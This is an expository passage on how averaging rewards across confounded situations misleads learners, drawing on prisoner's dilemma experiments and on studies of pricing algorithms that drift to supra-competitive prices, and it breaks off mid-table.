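The partner accounts for 96% of the error in the comparison. The payoffs matter less because they inflate both averages. The player mostly cooperates in the game where mutual cooperation pays 19 instead of 10, and mostly defects in the game where mutual defection pays 8 instead of 1. These two errors nearly cancel when the learner compares its actions, as the doctor's errors did when each treatment went mainly to the patients it suited. The partner's and the payoffs' contributions add up exactly to the total error here because the example is symmetrical. With other cooperation rates or a different mix of games, there would usually be an extra term for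 their combined effect.

### A game that players see but do not sort by

Players' cooperation varies from game to game, so they must be responding to the payoffs on the screen. But a player who keeps one average reward for cooperating and one for defecting, across all games, ignores the game when interpreting a reward. The game is then a hidden variable in the player's learning, even though the player can see it.

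People can tell the games apart, so if they pool their experience across games, it isn't because the games look the same to them. Vlaev and Chater showed 56 participants pairs of games and asked in which one other people would be more likely to cooperate. Participants picked the game with the higher index in 85% of trials when the indices differed by only 0.1, and in at least 93% when they differed by more.

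Sorting the rewards by game removes the reversal in the worked example. The learner would see that cooperating averages 1 and defecting 9.2 in one game, and that cooperating averages 17.1 and defecting 18.1 in the other, so it would defect in both. It wouldn't need to know its partners' moves, because within each game they are independent of its own.

That independence is a strong assumption for the 0.9 game. Defecting there gains a player just 1 point, whatever the partner does, while the partner's cooperation is worth 19 points. If the players' moves within that game had a correlation of more than 1/19, or about 5%, cooperating would have the higher average even after a learner sorted its rewards by game. Some shared background or mood could easily produce that much correlation. In the 0.1 game, the correlation would have to exceed 80%. A learner that sorted its rewards might therefore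 keep cooperating in the most cooperative games and stop in the others.

A player who cooperates at the rates in the example earns 12.79 points per round. If that player alone corrected its mistake and defected in every game, it would earn 13.65, only 0.86 more. If everyone did so, each player would earn 8 points in the first game and 1 in the second, an average of 4.5. The whole population therefore earns much more when the averages mislead each learner about the effect of its own action.

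### How far the habit can spread

A learner that averages its rewards across games and finds that cooperation has the higher average will cooperate more in every game, including those in which few others cooperate. If all players do this, cooperation rates in different games become more alike, which weakens the correlation that made cooperation's average high. Similarly, the hospital destroyed the pattern in its records by giving every patient the puncture.

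A small model shows where this could end. In the worked example, the odds of cooperating are 1 to 9 in one game and 9 to 1 in the other. Suppose that a stronger general habit of cooperation multiplies both odds by the same factor, that all players share the habit, and that their averages cover only recent rounds. If the factor is 9, players cooperate in 50% of the uncooperative games and 99% of the cooperative ones. Both actions then average about 14.1 points, so the habit stops growing. If it grew any stronger, defection would have the higher average and the habit would weaken.

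The habit also dies out if it is too weak. When it multiplies the odds of cooperating by about a tenth, players cooperate in 1% of the uncooperative games and 47% of the cooperative ones, and both actions average about 8.8 points. Below that level, defection has the higher average and the habit disappears. In this model, average-reward learning can sustain a high level of cooperation but can't start it from almost nothing. Something else has to make people cooperate in the cooperative games first.

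Individual players may also differ in how strongly their choices depend on the game. *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* gives two possible explanations for the gradual rise in average cooperation. Each person may have a cut-off and always cooperate above it, or each may cooperate with a probability that rises smoothly. Someone with a cut-off between the two games in the example would always cooperate in the 0.9 game and never in the 0.1 game. That person's averages would be 17.1 for cooperating and 9.2 for defecting. Sorting by game couldn't correct this comparison, because the person would have tried only one action in each game.

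Players who do not treat their games as separate can also end up cooperating less. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* models people who play two repeated games at the same time. Cooperating costs 1 in both, and the benefit is 5 in one and 3 in the other. When a player had the same partner in both games, players often cooperated in both. When the partners differed, cooperation was consistently low. These differences disappeared when players had to treat the games as independent. These results don't contradict the argument about one-shot games, because players in this model keep their partners and can respond to what those partners did earlier.

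### The same game every time

If strangers play one fixed game, the game can't correlate their moves. If nothing else correlates them, defecting earns a higher average reward than cooperating, and average-reward learners should gradually stop cooperating.

This fits the decline in the repeated-game experiments where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, in which participants played games with the same payoffs again and again. The pooling account's clearest prediction is that cooperation should fade with experience in a fixed game but persist when the games vary enough. Novelty could also matter, since people who face a new payoff table every round may take longer to settle into a routine. A fair comparison would therefore have to vary the tables in both conditions and change only how much cooperativeness varied. Multiplying all the payoffs in a table by the same number would change the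 table without changing its cooperativeness index.

### Sessions with more cooperative games

Vlaev and Chater varied how often each of the nine games came up. In one condition, the game with an index of 0.1 appeared 16 times in 50 rounds and the game with an index of 0.9 appeared twice, and the average index was 0.33. The other condition reversed these frequencies, for an average of 0.67. Each condition had 16 participants. In every round, participants played an anonymous member of their group of eight. They predicted how likely that person was to cooperate, chose a move, and then learned their partner's move and their own earnings.

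Participants cooperated 59% of the time in the high-index sessions and 41% in the low-index ones. Sessions with more cooperative games would contain more cooperation even if nobody learned anything, so testing for learning requires comparing choices in the same game across sessions. In a later summary of the experiment, Vlaev and Chater describe cooperation as higher across all types of game in the high-index sessions. They had set out to test whether people judge a game by contrast with the average of those around it, which would have made a given game seem less inviting among cooperative ones. They found the opposite and attributed it to reinforcement, with people cooperating more in the high-index sessions because cooperation earned more there.

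Defecting also earns more in those sessions, because there are more cooperators to exploit. If everyone again cooperates at a rate equal to the index, the average rewards in the games' basic payoffs would be 13.2 for cooperating and 12.7 for defecting in the high-index sessions, and 7.7 and 10.2 in the low-index ones. A learner that pooled its rewards would lean slightly towards cooperation in the high-index sessions and clearly towards defection in the low-index ones. The reinforcement account still fits these averages, but only narrowly, and the calculation assumes that participants followed the index exactly.

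The evidence is weaker than the reported significance level (p = .005) suggests, because the statistical test treated the 32 participants as independent. They made up only four groups of eight, two in each condition. Members of a group kept meeting each other, so anything that moved a group towards cooperation would have affected all eight of them.

Vlaev and Chater then repeated the design with imaginary partners and no feedback. Cooperation was 60% with the high-index mix and 54% with the low-index mix, which was not a significant difference. They took this as strong support for the view that actual rewards had caused the earlier difference. But removing feedback prevents people from learning how cooperative the other participants are, as well as which action earns more, so expectations could explain the result equally well.

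Another of their experiments gave evidence against reinforcement. One group played games with indices of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, and a second group played games with indices of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The second set has the higher average index, so if the effect of rewards had spread across games, the second group should have cooperated more in the 0.5 game. They cooperated in 16% of those games, compared with 40% in the first group. Participants apparently judged the 0.5 game against the others they played, so it seemed more cooperative alongside 0.1 than alongside 0.9. The difference also appeared without feedback, when the second group cooperated 28% of the time and the first group 80%. Vlaev and Chater reported a related effect in *Context effects in games* (2007), where the order of very cooperative and very uncooperative games changed how much people cooperated.

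Contrast between games affects how closely people's choices follow the index, so it matters for the pooling account. Two players who have seen different games may react differently to the one they now share, which would make their moves match less often. If both have seen the same games, contrast can exaggerate the differences between those games and make the players' moves match more often.

### A partner that always follows the index

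In *Debiasing context effects in strategic decisions*, Vlaev and Chater (2008) had 48 participants play against a computer program, a partner with no history or context of its own. The program cooperated with a probability equal to the game's index, 10% of the time in the 0.1 game and 90% in the 0.9 game, just as partners do in the worked example. The experimenters told participants that they were playing a computer that responded as most people do in such games.

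The eight participants who played the high-index mix cooperated 38% of the time, and the eight who played the low-index mix cooperated 14% of the time. Against the program, the contrast effects from the earlier study were no longer significant, but the effect of the mix remained. Because each participant played alone, this experiment avoids the problem of groups drifting together. However, this comparison included only 16 participants, and the difference was only moderately significant (p = .039).

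The rewards in this experiment probably didn't favour cooperation in either condition. If each participant's cooperation rose in proportion to the index and averaged the reported rates, cooperating would have earned about 13.2 points in the high-index sessions and defecting about 14. In the low-index sessions, they would have earned about 7.7 and 10.7. Participants who defect in many of the cooperative games often earn 20 points for it, which raises the average for defecting. In the high-index sessions, cooperating would have earned more than defecting only if participants had cooperated at a rate of at least nine tenths of the index.

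An average-reward learner would therefore have preferred defection in both conditions, but by a smaller margin in the high-index sessions. Consistent with this, participants cooperated less than half the time in both conditions, but more often in the high-index sessions. This is evidence that rewards from one game can affect choices in another, though not an example of the reversal, in which cooperation has the higher average reward. Vlaev and Chater call the effect a bias because participants cooperated more than was good for them.

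### Friends and foes

The players' relationship, rather than the payoffs, can be what influences both players' choices. People may cooperate with friends and defect against foes, and expect the same in return. *Prisoner's Dilemma Games between Friends and Foes* (Grinberg, Tomic and Hristova, 2013) looked for Simpson's paradox effects in this setting. If the payoffs are the same for friends and foes, any error in the average rewards must come from the partners' behaviour.

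In a separate experiment, Hristova, Grinberg and colleagues (2013), in *Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, used payoffs of 50, 40, 15 and 10, which give an index of 0.625 and make a reversal fairly easy. Suppose that half of a person's games are with friends and half with foes, and that each player cooperates 80% of the time in games between friends and 20% of the time in games between foes. When the person cooperates, the other player also cooperates in 68% of cases, and the person averages 30.4 points. When the person defects, the other player cooperates in 32% of cases, and the person averages 26.2. The interventional rewards are 25 for cooperating and 32.5 for defecting. Cooperation would keep the higher average until the rates narrowed to about 74% with friends and 26% with foes.

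The experiment suggests that a label alone can influence both players. Forty pairs each played the game 40 times, and the instructions described them as team-mates, as chief and subordinate, as partners, as opponents, or simply as players. Opponents cooperated significantly less than team-mates, partners, or chiefs and subordinates. Both players in an opponent pair cooperated in only about 8% of their games, compared with about 31% for chiefs and subordinates, although one pair who cooperated every time inflated the second figure. Each pair stayed together and had only one label, so nobody could pool rewards from different relationships. The two players in a pair could also respond to each other's earlier moves.

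Real friends also meet again, so someone who betrays a friend for 50 points may lose many later rounds of 40. They probably also care what happens to the friend. If the average reward for cooperating is high partly because cooperation keeps friends friendly, that part is an effect of the action. Correcting for friendship as if it were fixed beforehand, like the size of a kidney stone before treatment, would then wrongly remove that effect from the comparison.

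### Expectations, reciprocity and evidence

Many people are conditional cooperators, willing to cooperate if they expect the other person to. They would cooperate more in inviting games even if they had learned nothing from average rewards. This explanation can be compatible with the pooling account, because the model of a spreading habit requires people who already respond to the game, as conditional cooperators do. Their behaviour could create the correlation, and average rewards could then stop them from learning to defect.

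Expectations and reward are competing explanations of why people keep cooperating, and there is good evidence for expectations. With human partners, Vlaev and Chater's participants predicted that others would cooperate 59% of the time in the high-index sessions and 40% in the low-index ones, and they cooperated 59% and 41% of the time themselves. Against Vlaev and Chater's program, the predictions were 75% and 30%, and participants cooperated about half as often as they predicted the program would in both conditions. In each study, cooperation changed roughly in proportion to expectations, which leaves little for a separate effect of reward to explain. However, these are group averages, and people may form their predictions by assuming that others will do what they themselves are inclined to do.

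*Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* also found that people who believed their partner would cooperate were more likely to cooperate, in both one-shot and repeated games. In later parts of that experiment, these beliefs correlated at 0.76 with how often the participant's past partners had cooperated. A run of cooperative partners therefore raises both a person's expectations and the average reward for cooperating, and observing what people do after such a run can't show which of the two explains their behavior.

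Vlaev and Chater tried to rule out expectations as an explanation. They argued that if anticipated rewards guided choices, people who expected more cooperation should have defected more, because defecting against a cooperator earns the most points. This would follow for someone who cares only about points, but such a person has reason to defect whatever the partner does. A conditional cooperator who expects cooperation will cooperate, as the participants did.

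A player might also cooperate because people tend to choose alike, which makes its own cooperation evidence that its partner will cooperate. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether that is a good reason to act. The pooled averages don't reflect this reasoning properly, because a player who can see the game should use that information. In the worked example, a player who knows that this is the 0.1 game should expect a 10% chance of cooperation whichever move it chooses, so even an evidential reasoner would defect. In the pooled data, a player's move predicts its partner's only because it indicates which game they are playing, and the player already knows that.

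If players are similar enough for their moves to match within a game, the evidential argument is stronger, especially when players give up little by cooperating. A correlation just above 5% would be enough in the 0.9 game, while the 0.1 game would require more than 80%. Evidential reasoning therefore predicts that people will cooperate more as the index rises, and they do. Participants who faced a program should have found the argument less persuasive, since the program's rule was fixed in advance, and they did cooperate less than those with human partners. But people may feel less obliged to be kind to a computer, and these participants had heard that the program behaved like most people.

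An experiment with two programs could separate the effect of average rewards from that of general expectations about the partner. One program would follow the index, and the other would cooperate half the time in every game. Vlaev and Chater rejected the second kind of program for their own study because participants would learn less from its responses about how cooperative each game was, but that would be an advantage here. If the two games from the worked example appeared equally often, both programs would cooperate in half of all rounds. A player who cooperated at a rate equal to the index would average about 15 points for cooperating and 10 for defecting against the first program, and about 9 and 14 against the second. If pooled rewards drive people's choices, cooperation should last against the first program and fade against the second, even in the 0.1 game, where the first program cooperates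 less than the second. In that game, conditional cooperators who had learned how each program behaves would instead cooperate more with the second program.

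## Sellers whose price experiments move together

Two sellers who compete on price face much the same choice as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both charge a high price, but either can earn still more by undercutting the other. Many online sellers leave this decision to software that tries out prices and records the profit from each. If two sellers' programs tend to try high prices at the same time, high prices will look more profitable in both sets of records than they are, because when each seller tried a high price, its rival was usually charging one too.

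The sellers here face the same market in every round, and their prices match because of how they experiment, whereas moves in the prisoner's dilemmas match because the games vary in cooperativeness. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, found in simulations that sellers who ignore each other's prices can end up charging close to the monopoly price.

### Two benchmarks for the price

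In the model, each seller faces the demand

d = α − βp + γp′ + noise,

where p is the seller's own price and p′ is its rival's. The seller loses β sales for each unit it adds to its price, and gains γ sales for each unit the rival adds. β is larger than γ. Costs are zero, so profit is price times sales.

A seller that knew this formula and the rival's price would charge (α + γp′)/(2β). If both sellers do so, they reach the Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its price alone. The joint-monopoly price is the one that a single owner of both products would choose. The two prices are

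Nash price = α/(2β − γ)

joint-monopoly price = α/(2β − 2γ).

The simulations used α = 0.48, β = 0.9 and γ = 0.6, which give a Nash price of 0.40 and a joint-monopoly price of 0.80. Each seller earns 0.144 per round if both charge 0.40, and 0.192, a third more, if both charge 0.80. But a seller whose rival charges 0.80 would earn the most, 0.256, by charging about 0.53.

The sellers know none of this. Each sees only its own profit, with some random noise, and treats that profit as depending only on its own price. Its model of the market is misspecified because it omits the rival's price, which is a hidden variable.

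### The upper-confidence-bound algorithm

Each seller sets its prices with an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, or UCB, which treats every possible price as an arm of a multi-armed bandit. The algorithm first tries each price once. In every later round t, it calculates an index for each price,

index = average profit at that price + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the seller has charged that price. It then charges the price with the highest index, updates that price's average and count, and repeats the calculation. It chooses at random only when indices tie.

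The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose that in the first 100 rounds a seller charged one price 80 times and another 20 times. In the next round the bonuses are 0.34 and 0.68, so the seller tries the less-used price again unless its average profit is at least 0.34 lower. A single seller facing steady demand would eventually find its best price this way. The main simulations used a refined version, which gives a smaller bonus to prices whose profits have varied little and discards prices that have clearly performed worse.

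### Why low noise keeps the tests together

UCB involves almost no randomness, so two sellers with identical records will charge the same price. Hansen and colleagues study an extreme case with two possible prices and no noise. They prove that the sellers always charge the same price from the third round on, barring exact ties, and that the share of rounds at the low price shrinks to zero.

In one example, two sellers each choose between prices of 0.40 and 0.80. A seller earns 0.144 if both charge the low price, 0.192 if both charge the high one, 0.24 if it alone charges the low price, and nothing if it alone charges the high one. Each seller has to try both prices in the first two rounds. If they try them in the same order, both record 0.144 for the low price and 0.192 for the high price. Each price then has the same index for both sellers, so they make the same choice in the third round,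 earn the same profit, and still have identical records in the fourth.

Neither seller ever finds out that undercutting would earn 0.24. Together they behave like one owner choosing whether to price both products at 0.40 or at 0.80. The index formula implies that they would charge the low price in only about 11,000 of the first 2 million rounds.

If the sellers try the prices in opposite orders, each records 0.24 for the low price and 0 for the high one. Both records correctly show a higher average for the low price, but they are again identical, so the sellers charge matching prices from then on. Each further trial then earns 0.144 at the low price or 0.192 at the high price. The low price's average falls towards 0.144 and the high price's average rises towards 0.192, so the high price eventually has the higher average.

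Noise can stop the sellers' prices from moving together. One seller's early trial of a price may go well while the other's goes badly, so they try different prices next. Each then faces a rival whose price is only weakly correlated with its own, and the low price earns it more on average. Once both mostly charge the low price, they are unlikely to return to the high one in the same round, so the high price's average reward falls further. Hansen and colleagues leave open how much noise this takes.

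### Simulated prices

In the main simulations, each seller chose among 91 prices, from 0.10 to 1.00, for 2 million rounds. Hansen and colleagues ran 500 simulations at each noise level and looked at the last 1,000 rounds. The last column of the table gives each seller's profit as a share of the most it could have earned against its rival's actual prices.

| Noise added to each profit | Median price | Simulations with the two prices less than 0.01 apart | Share of best possible profit |
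|---|---|---|---|
| up to ±10 | 0.47 | 3% | 95% |
| up to ±5 | 0.45 | 4% | 96% |
| up to ±2.5 | 0.48 | 7% | 96% |
| up to ±1 | 0.64 | 25% | 89% |
| up to ±0.4 | 0.70 | 54% | 83% |
| up to ±0.2 | 0.74 | 64% | 81% |
| up to ±0.1 | 0.75 | 69% | 81% |

Hansen and colleagues report that prices do not differ significantly from the Nash price of 0.40 when noise is highest, or from the joint-monopoly price of 0.80 when noise is lowest. Ignoring the rival costs a seller about 5% of its possible profit when noise is high. The loss rises to almost a fifth when noise is low, because the seller misses the chance to undercut the rival.

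Two sellers could reach the same price without experimenting together, so these figures alone do not establish the cause. Two control simulations give more direct evidence. In one, both sellers charged a random price in 1% of rounds and otherwise charged the price with the highest average profit so far. Their prices settled at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. In the other, one seller used UCB and its rival copied each price immediately. Prices ranged from 0.65 with the most noise to 0.80 with the least, almost exactly what a monopolist using the same algorithm would charge.

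A learner that mixes a few coin-flip rounds into its averages may still rank its actions wrongly. A little randomisation was enough here, probably because a seller tries prices other than its current favourite mostly at random moments, when the rival is usually charging its own favourite. The average for such a price then comes mostly from independent trials.

### The demand curve that a seller learns

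UCB keeps a separate average for each price, but the error is easier to calculate if the seller fits a straight line to its sales. Suppose that in the seller's data the rival's price averages m + kp when the seller's own price is p. If the two prices are unrelated, k is 0, and if they always rise and fall by the same amount, k is 1. Substituting m + kp for the rival's price in the demand formula gives

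average sales at price p = (α + γm) − (β − γk)p.

The fitted slope is −β + γk, but the causal effect of the seller raising its own price by one unit is −β. When both prices rise together, the seller loses customers because of its own increase, gains some because of the rival's, and attributes the net change to its own price. The covariance formula measures this confounding, with prices as the actions.

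A seller that trusted the fitted line would charge (α + γm)/[2(β − γk)]. For two identical sellers to stay at a price p, this formula has to give p, and the rival's price m + kp has to equal p as well, so m = (1 − k)p. Putting this into the formula and solving for p gives

p = α/(2β − γ − γk).

The result is the Nash price when k is 0 and the joint-monopoly price when k is 1. With α = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the prices are as follows.

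| k | Fitted slope | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) derive the two extreme cases in the online appendix to *Algorithmic Collusion* and call the argument "almost correct". The formula gives the price for a given k, but k depends on the prices that the sellers' algorithms chose earlier, so one has to study the algorithms to find out which k arises.

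The average profits show why a seller would stay at the high price. Suppose both sellers have been charging about 1.00, and their prices vary slightly but always match. The middle column below gives the average profit a seller would record at each price, and the last column gives what it would earn if it changed its price while its rival stayed at 1.00.

| Own price | Profit if the rival's price matches | Profit if the rival stays at 1.00 |
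|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.469 | 0.563 |
| 0.90 | 0.495 | 0.540 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1.10 | 0.495 | 0.440 |

The seller would earn 12.5% more by charging 0.75, but its records make its current price look best. If both sellers corrected this mistake, they would end up at the Nash price and earn only 0.444 each, so the mistake benefits both of them at their customers' expense.

### The sign of the error

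The abstract of the published version of *Algorithmic Collusion* states that sellers' models "overestimate the own price sensitivity, resulting in higher prices". In everyday language this is backwards, because a seller that overestimated how readily customers leave when prices rise would charge less.

The sentence is correct if "price sensitivity" means the signed slope. A change from −1 to −0.5 is then an increase, even though customers now look only half as sensitive. Hansen and colleagues confirm this reading in the online appendix, where they describe the estimated sensitivity as "higher (lower in absolute value)". This means the sellers underestimate how many customers they would lose by raising their prices.

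### Rivals that respond and rivals that only seem to

A high price is not a mistake if the rival actually responds to the seller's price. In the control simulation with price matching, the rival copied every price the seller set, so the seller's action caused the rival's price. A seller facing such a rival should expect that cutting its price to 0.75 will bring the rival down to 0.75 too. In this case, the middle column of the profit table gives both the interventional and the average rewards, and the seller's best price is 1.00.

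The same sales records could therefore come from a rival that copies the seller or from one that merely runs the same experiments. The seller could get the right answer in both cases by choosing some prices at random and tallying their results separately, because a rival that copies prices would copy the random ones too, while a rival with its own schedule would not.

Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes without Collusion*, model firms that confuse the two kinds of rival. Each firm sees its rival's price and averages between two theories of how that price is set. One theory is that the price is constant. The other is that it is a linear function of the firm's own price p, m + kp, which the firm estimates from past prices. In reality, neither price responds to the other within a round, and each includes an independent random shock. The firms maximise only the current round's profit,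 so they have no reason to punish or reward a rival.

In the long run, the estimates of k converge to zero and prices converge to the Nash level, but prices repeatedly jump before then. By chance, the two firms' shocks sometimes move in the same direction for a while, which raises both estimates of k. Both firms then raise their prices, and because they do so together, their estimates rise further. In Cho and Williams's main example, prices climb within a few rounds from about the Nash price of 0.77 to nearly the joint-monopoly price of 1.67.

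Once prices are near the top, they stop rising and the correlation fades. One firm then cuts its price and the other undercuts it. The pattern resembles a cartel breaking up in a price war, although neither firm is trying to cooperate or retaliate. These episodes become exponentially rarer as the firms give less weight to each new observation. The firms still come to rely almost entirely on the theory that the rival responds, because prices based on it have earned more on average.

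These firms make the error even though they see the rival's price. To find the effect of their own prices, they would have to hold the rival's price fixed, but they predict that it will move with theirs.

### Earlier work on firms that ignore their rivals

Economists studied this problem long before pricing software was common. Hansen and colleagues trace work on sellers who wrongly act as if they were monopolists to a 1975 paper by Alan Kirman on how firms learn about demand. In 2015, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt analysed two sellers who repeatedly fit a line to their own past prices and sales and charge the price that would be best if that line were correct. According to Hansen and colleagues, Cooper and his coauthors found that the outcome depends on what the sellers already know.

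If each seller knows the true slope −β and estimates only the intercept, prices converge to the Nash level. The estimated intercept includes the effect of the rival's average price, so the seller ends up charging its true best response without knowing it has a rival.

If each seller instead knows α and estimates only the slope, prices converge to the joint-monopoly level. When both sellers charge p, each sells α − (β − γ)p. A line that starts at α and passes through that point has a slope of −(β − γ), and the best price for that line is α/(2β − 2γ). This error arises even if the sellers do not vary their prices together, because each seller treats α as the amount it would sell if only its own product were free, when α is the amount it would sell if both products were free.

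If the sellers know neither number, prices can settle above, below or at the Nash level, depending on where they start. Cooper and his co-authors proved this by constructing, for each target price, a short history that leaves the sellers stuck there. The proof shows that these prices can persist, but not which ones ordinary sellers would reach.

### Exploring first and optimising afterwards

In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) study which prices sellers would reach. Their model has any number of identical firms with linear demand. In the first phase, each firm charges random prices around its own average, independently of the others. In the second phase, each firm stops experimenting. Each round, it fits a line to all its past prices and sales and charges the price that maximises predicted profit.

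The firms' prices can become correlated as soon as they start to optimise, so independent prices in the first phase may not lead them to the Nash price. For example, with α = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.5 as before, and no noise in demand, two firms that explore prices very close to 0.50 each sell about 0.75 units per round. If both correctly estimate a slope of −1, each fits the line 1.25 − p, for which the best price is 0.625. Both firms raise their prices to 0.625 and expect to sell 0.625 units each, but each sells 0.6875 because the other's price also rose.

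If the firms varied their prices so little in the first phase that this jump dominates the data, the new line passes through sales of 0.75 at a price of 0.50 and sales of 0.6875 at a price of 0.625. Its slope is −0.5, and the best price based on this line is 1.00, the joint-monopoly price. The data became confounded because the firms responded sensibly to the unconfounded data from the first phase.

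The main theorem of Baek and colleagues gives a sufficient condition for prices to end up above the Nash level. The condition holds when every firm's average price in the first phase is above its best response to the average of the others, or when every firm's is below it. Roughly, this means the firms explored similar prices on the same side of the Nash price. With two firms, at least a quarter of the possible pairs of starting averages meet the condition, whatever the demand parameters.

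They also calculate how high prices go when all firms explore around the same price with very little variation and then optimise for a very long time. If the firms start below the Nash price, they reach the joint-monopoly price, provided that the model's price cap allows it. If they start between the Nash and joint-monopoly prices, they first cut their prices together, which makes customers look less sensitive to price, and prices then rise back to where they started. The outcome is less predictable when firms start near the Nash price. In simulations with two firms that had explored around 0.66, just below the Nash price of 0.667, about a quarter of runs stayed near the Nash price and the rest went close to 1.00.

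Baek and colleagues also simulated 801 representative rental homes in Boston, treating each as a separate firm. They chose the landlords' costs so that actual rents were the Nash equilibrium; joint-monopoly rents were then about 25% higher. The median simulated rent ended up above the actual one for most of the starting levels they tried, and rents were already too high after five rounds of optimisation. These simulations suggest that the effect does not depend on linear demand or identical products. They assume that current rents are competitive, and they are not evidence that Boston's landlords price this way.

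More random variation in the first phase brings final prices closer to the Nash level, because it gives each firm more data in which the other firms' prices are unrelated to its own. Baek and colleagues also cite two other 2026 studies, by Light and Wang and by Yang and co-authors, in which firms keep making small independent changes to their prices. Those firms converge to the Nash price unless something else, such as imitation, links them. Apparently, firms that experiment early and then stop may not reach the Nash price.

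### Algorithms that reach the competitive price

Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, argue that the risk of such high prices is often overstated. They prove that a class of "mean-based" learning algorithms reaches the Nash price or comes very close to it in standard models of price competition, including one with identical sellers and linear demand. A mean-based algorithm almost never charges a price whose average profit is clearly lower than another's.

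The name is a little misleading, because the average covers every round, including those in which the seller charged something else. For each round, it includes what the price would have earned given what the rivals did. It therefore estimates the interventional reward, whereas UCB uses the action-conditional average.

One algorithm in the class, multiplicative weights, receives the profit that every price would have earned in each round. Another, Exp3, receives only the profit from the price it chose and estimates the profits from the other prices by inverse propensity weighting. This works because Exp3 chooses prices at random with known probabilities.

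The proof rules out prices step by step. If α = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.5, and a rival may charge anything from 0 to 1, a seller's best response lies between 0.50 and 0.75. Any price outside that range earns less than the nearer end of it, whatever the rival charges, so mean-based sellers stop charging such prices. Once rivals stay between 0.50 and 0.75, the best response lies between 0.625 and 0.6875, and the range keeps narrowing towards 0.667. Correlation between the sellers cannot stop this process, because the excluded prices are worse against every price the rival might still charge.

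Bichler and colleagues then tested algorithms that their theorem does not cover. They ran duopolies for 250,000 rounds each with three kinds of demand, one of which used Hansen and colleagues' parameters. Prices stayed high only when both sellers used UCB. Sellers that explored at random reached competitive prices, and so did almost every pair with different algorithms, even when one seller used UCB. With more than three sellers, the effect of UCB was much smaller. The journal version of *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* states that the effect vanishes as the number of sellers grows.

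These results show that ignoring a rival's price does not generally lead to high prices, and that UCB leads to them mainly because identical copies of it make the same choices at the same time. The theorem gives less assurance about practice, since Bichler and colleagues consider the known mean-based versions of Exp3 too slow for real use. Their evidence for the faster version comes from simulations.

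The objection is also weaker against Baek and colleagues' model. Their firms all use the same method, but the effect does not require identical records, matching experiments or a small number of firms. Baek and colleagues calculate a minimum probability that their condition is met, which rises with the number of firms if they explore prices within a common range. For the demand parameters in the examples above, this minimum is 37.5% with two firms and about 42% with ten.

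### Evidence from Amazon, and the question of collusion

Outsiders rarely know which pricing software real sellers use, so it is hard to tell whether those sellers resemble any of these models. Bichler and colleagues cite a count of 185 pricing algorithms from more than 130 companies in 2021. That variety makes sellers less likely to use identical algorithms, but competitors in one market could still buy the same popular product.

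Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of the effect in existing data on 830 best-selling Amazon products. For each product, they calculated the correlation between the prices of the two top-listed sellers. The correlations clustered near 0 and near 1, as in the simulations. The researchers had no direct measure of noise in demand, so they used the day-to-day variation in a product's number of new reviews. For products with the least variation, the top two sellers' prices were more closely correlated and were higher relative to other sellers' prices, although only the difference in relative prices was clearly significant.

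The pattern fits the model but has other possible explanations. For instance, sellers of the same product may share a supplier and change their prices when the supplier's prices change. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe the sellers' algorithms, costs or demand, and they do not claim that their mechanism produced the pattern.

Whether such high prices amount to collusion is also debatable. Cho and Williams quote a definition by the economist Joseph Harrington, under which colluding firms reward each other for keeping prices high and punish departures. The sellers in these models do neither. Cho and Williams conclude that high prices that rise together are not evidence of collusion without other evidence, such as information about the algorithm.

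An experiment on a single seller could help distinguish collusion from price experiments that happen to move together. If the seller cut its price at randomly chosen times, a colluding rival would retaliate, and the cuts would eventually stop being profitable. A rival that was merely running the same experiments would have no plan to retaliate, and the seller would find that it could have earned more by charging less.

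## Learners that fall into step with each other

Hansen and colleagues' sellers matched prices because both ran the same rule, with almost no randomness, on nearly identical records. Two learners that experiment randomly and independently can also end up making matching choices, because each learner's rewards depend on what the other has learned so far.

### The minimal social situation

In a minimal social situation, each player's choice determines whether the other player's payoff is good or bad, but doesn't affect their own. *Learning to cooperate without awareness in multiplayer minimal social situations* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with two parents who don't know that their children share snacks at school. Alf gives his son raisins or cheese sticks, and Beth gives her daughter popcorn or peanuts. Alf's son is allergic to peanuts and Beth's daughter to cheese,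 so each parent's choice determines whether the other's child falls ill.

Cooperating is the harmless choice and defecting is the harmful one. A player's choice does not affect its own payoff in that round. This is the cost-and-benefit version of the prisoner's dilemma with a cost of zero, so cooperation has the higher average reward whenever the players' choices are positively correlated, however weakly.

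The usual theory is that people play this game by a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, repeating an action after a good payoff and switching after a bad one. Colman and colleagues trace this theory to the psychologists Thibaut and Kelley in 1959 and regard the rule as a formal version of Thorndike's law of effect. The rule uses only the latest reward, whereas an average-reward learner uses all of them. If both players follow it exactly, the four possible starts lead to the following moves.

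| First round | Second round | Third round and after |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Only the first cooperates | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| Only the second cooperates | Both defect | Both cooperate |

In the third row, the first player gets a bad payoff because the other defected, so it switches to defection. The second player gets a good payoff and keeps defecting. Both now get bad payoffs, so both switch to cooperation, and from then on neither has a reason to change.

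Under this rule, a player cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and defects if they made different moves. Neither player knows that the other exists, but both apply the test to the same pair of moves, so their choices match in every round after the first.

### Learning in pairs and in larger groups

Real players take much longer. Sidowski ran the earliest experiments in the 1950s, with an electric shock as the bad payoff. Later researchers used points, and pairs typically cooperated about 75% of the time after 200 rounds.

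Colman and colleagues had 85 students press one of two keys 200 times, and paid them 5 pence or nothing after each press. Afterwards, no participant showed any sign of having guessed that other people were involved. Ten pairs produced these results:

| Rounds | Cooperation | Average correlation within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 57% | 0.12 |
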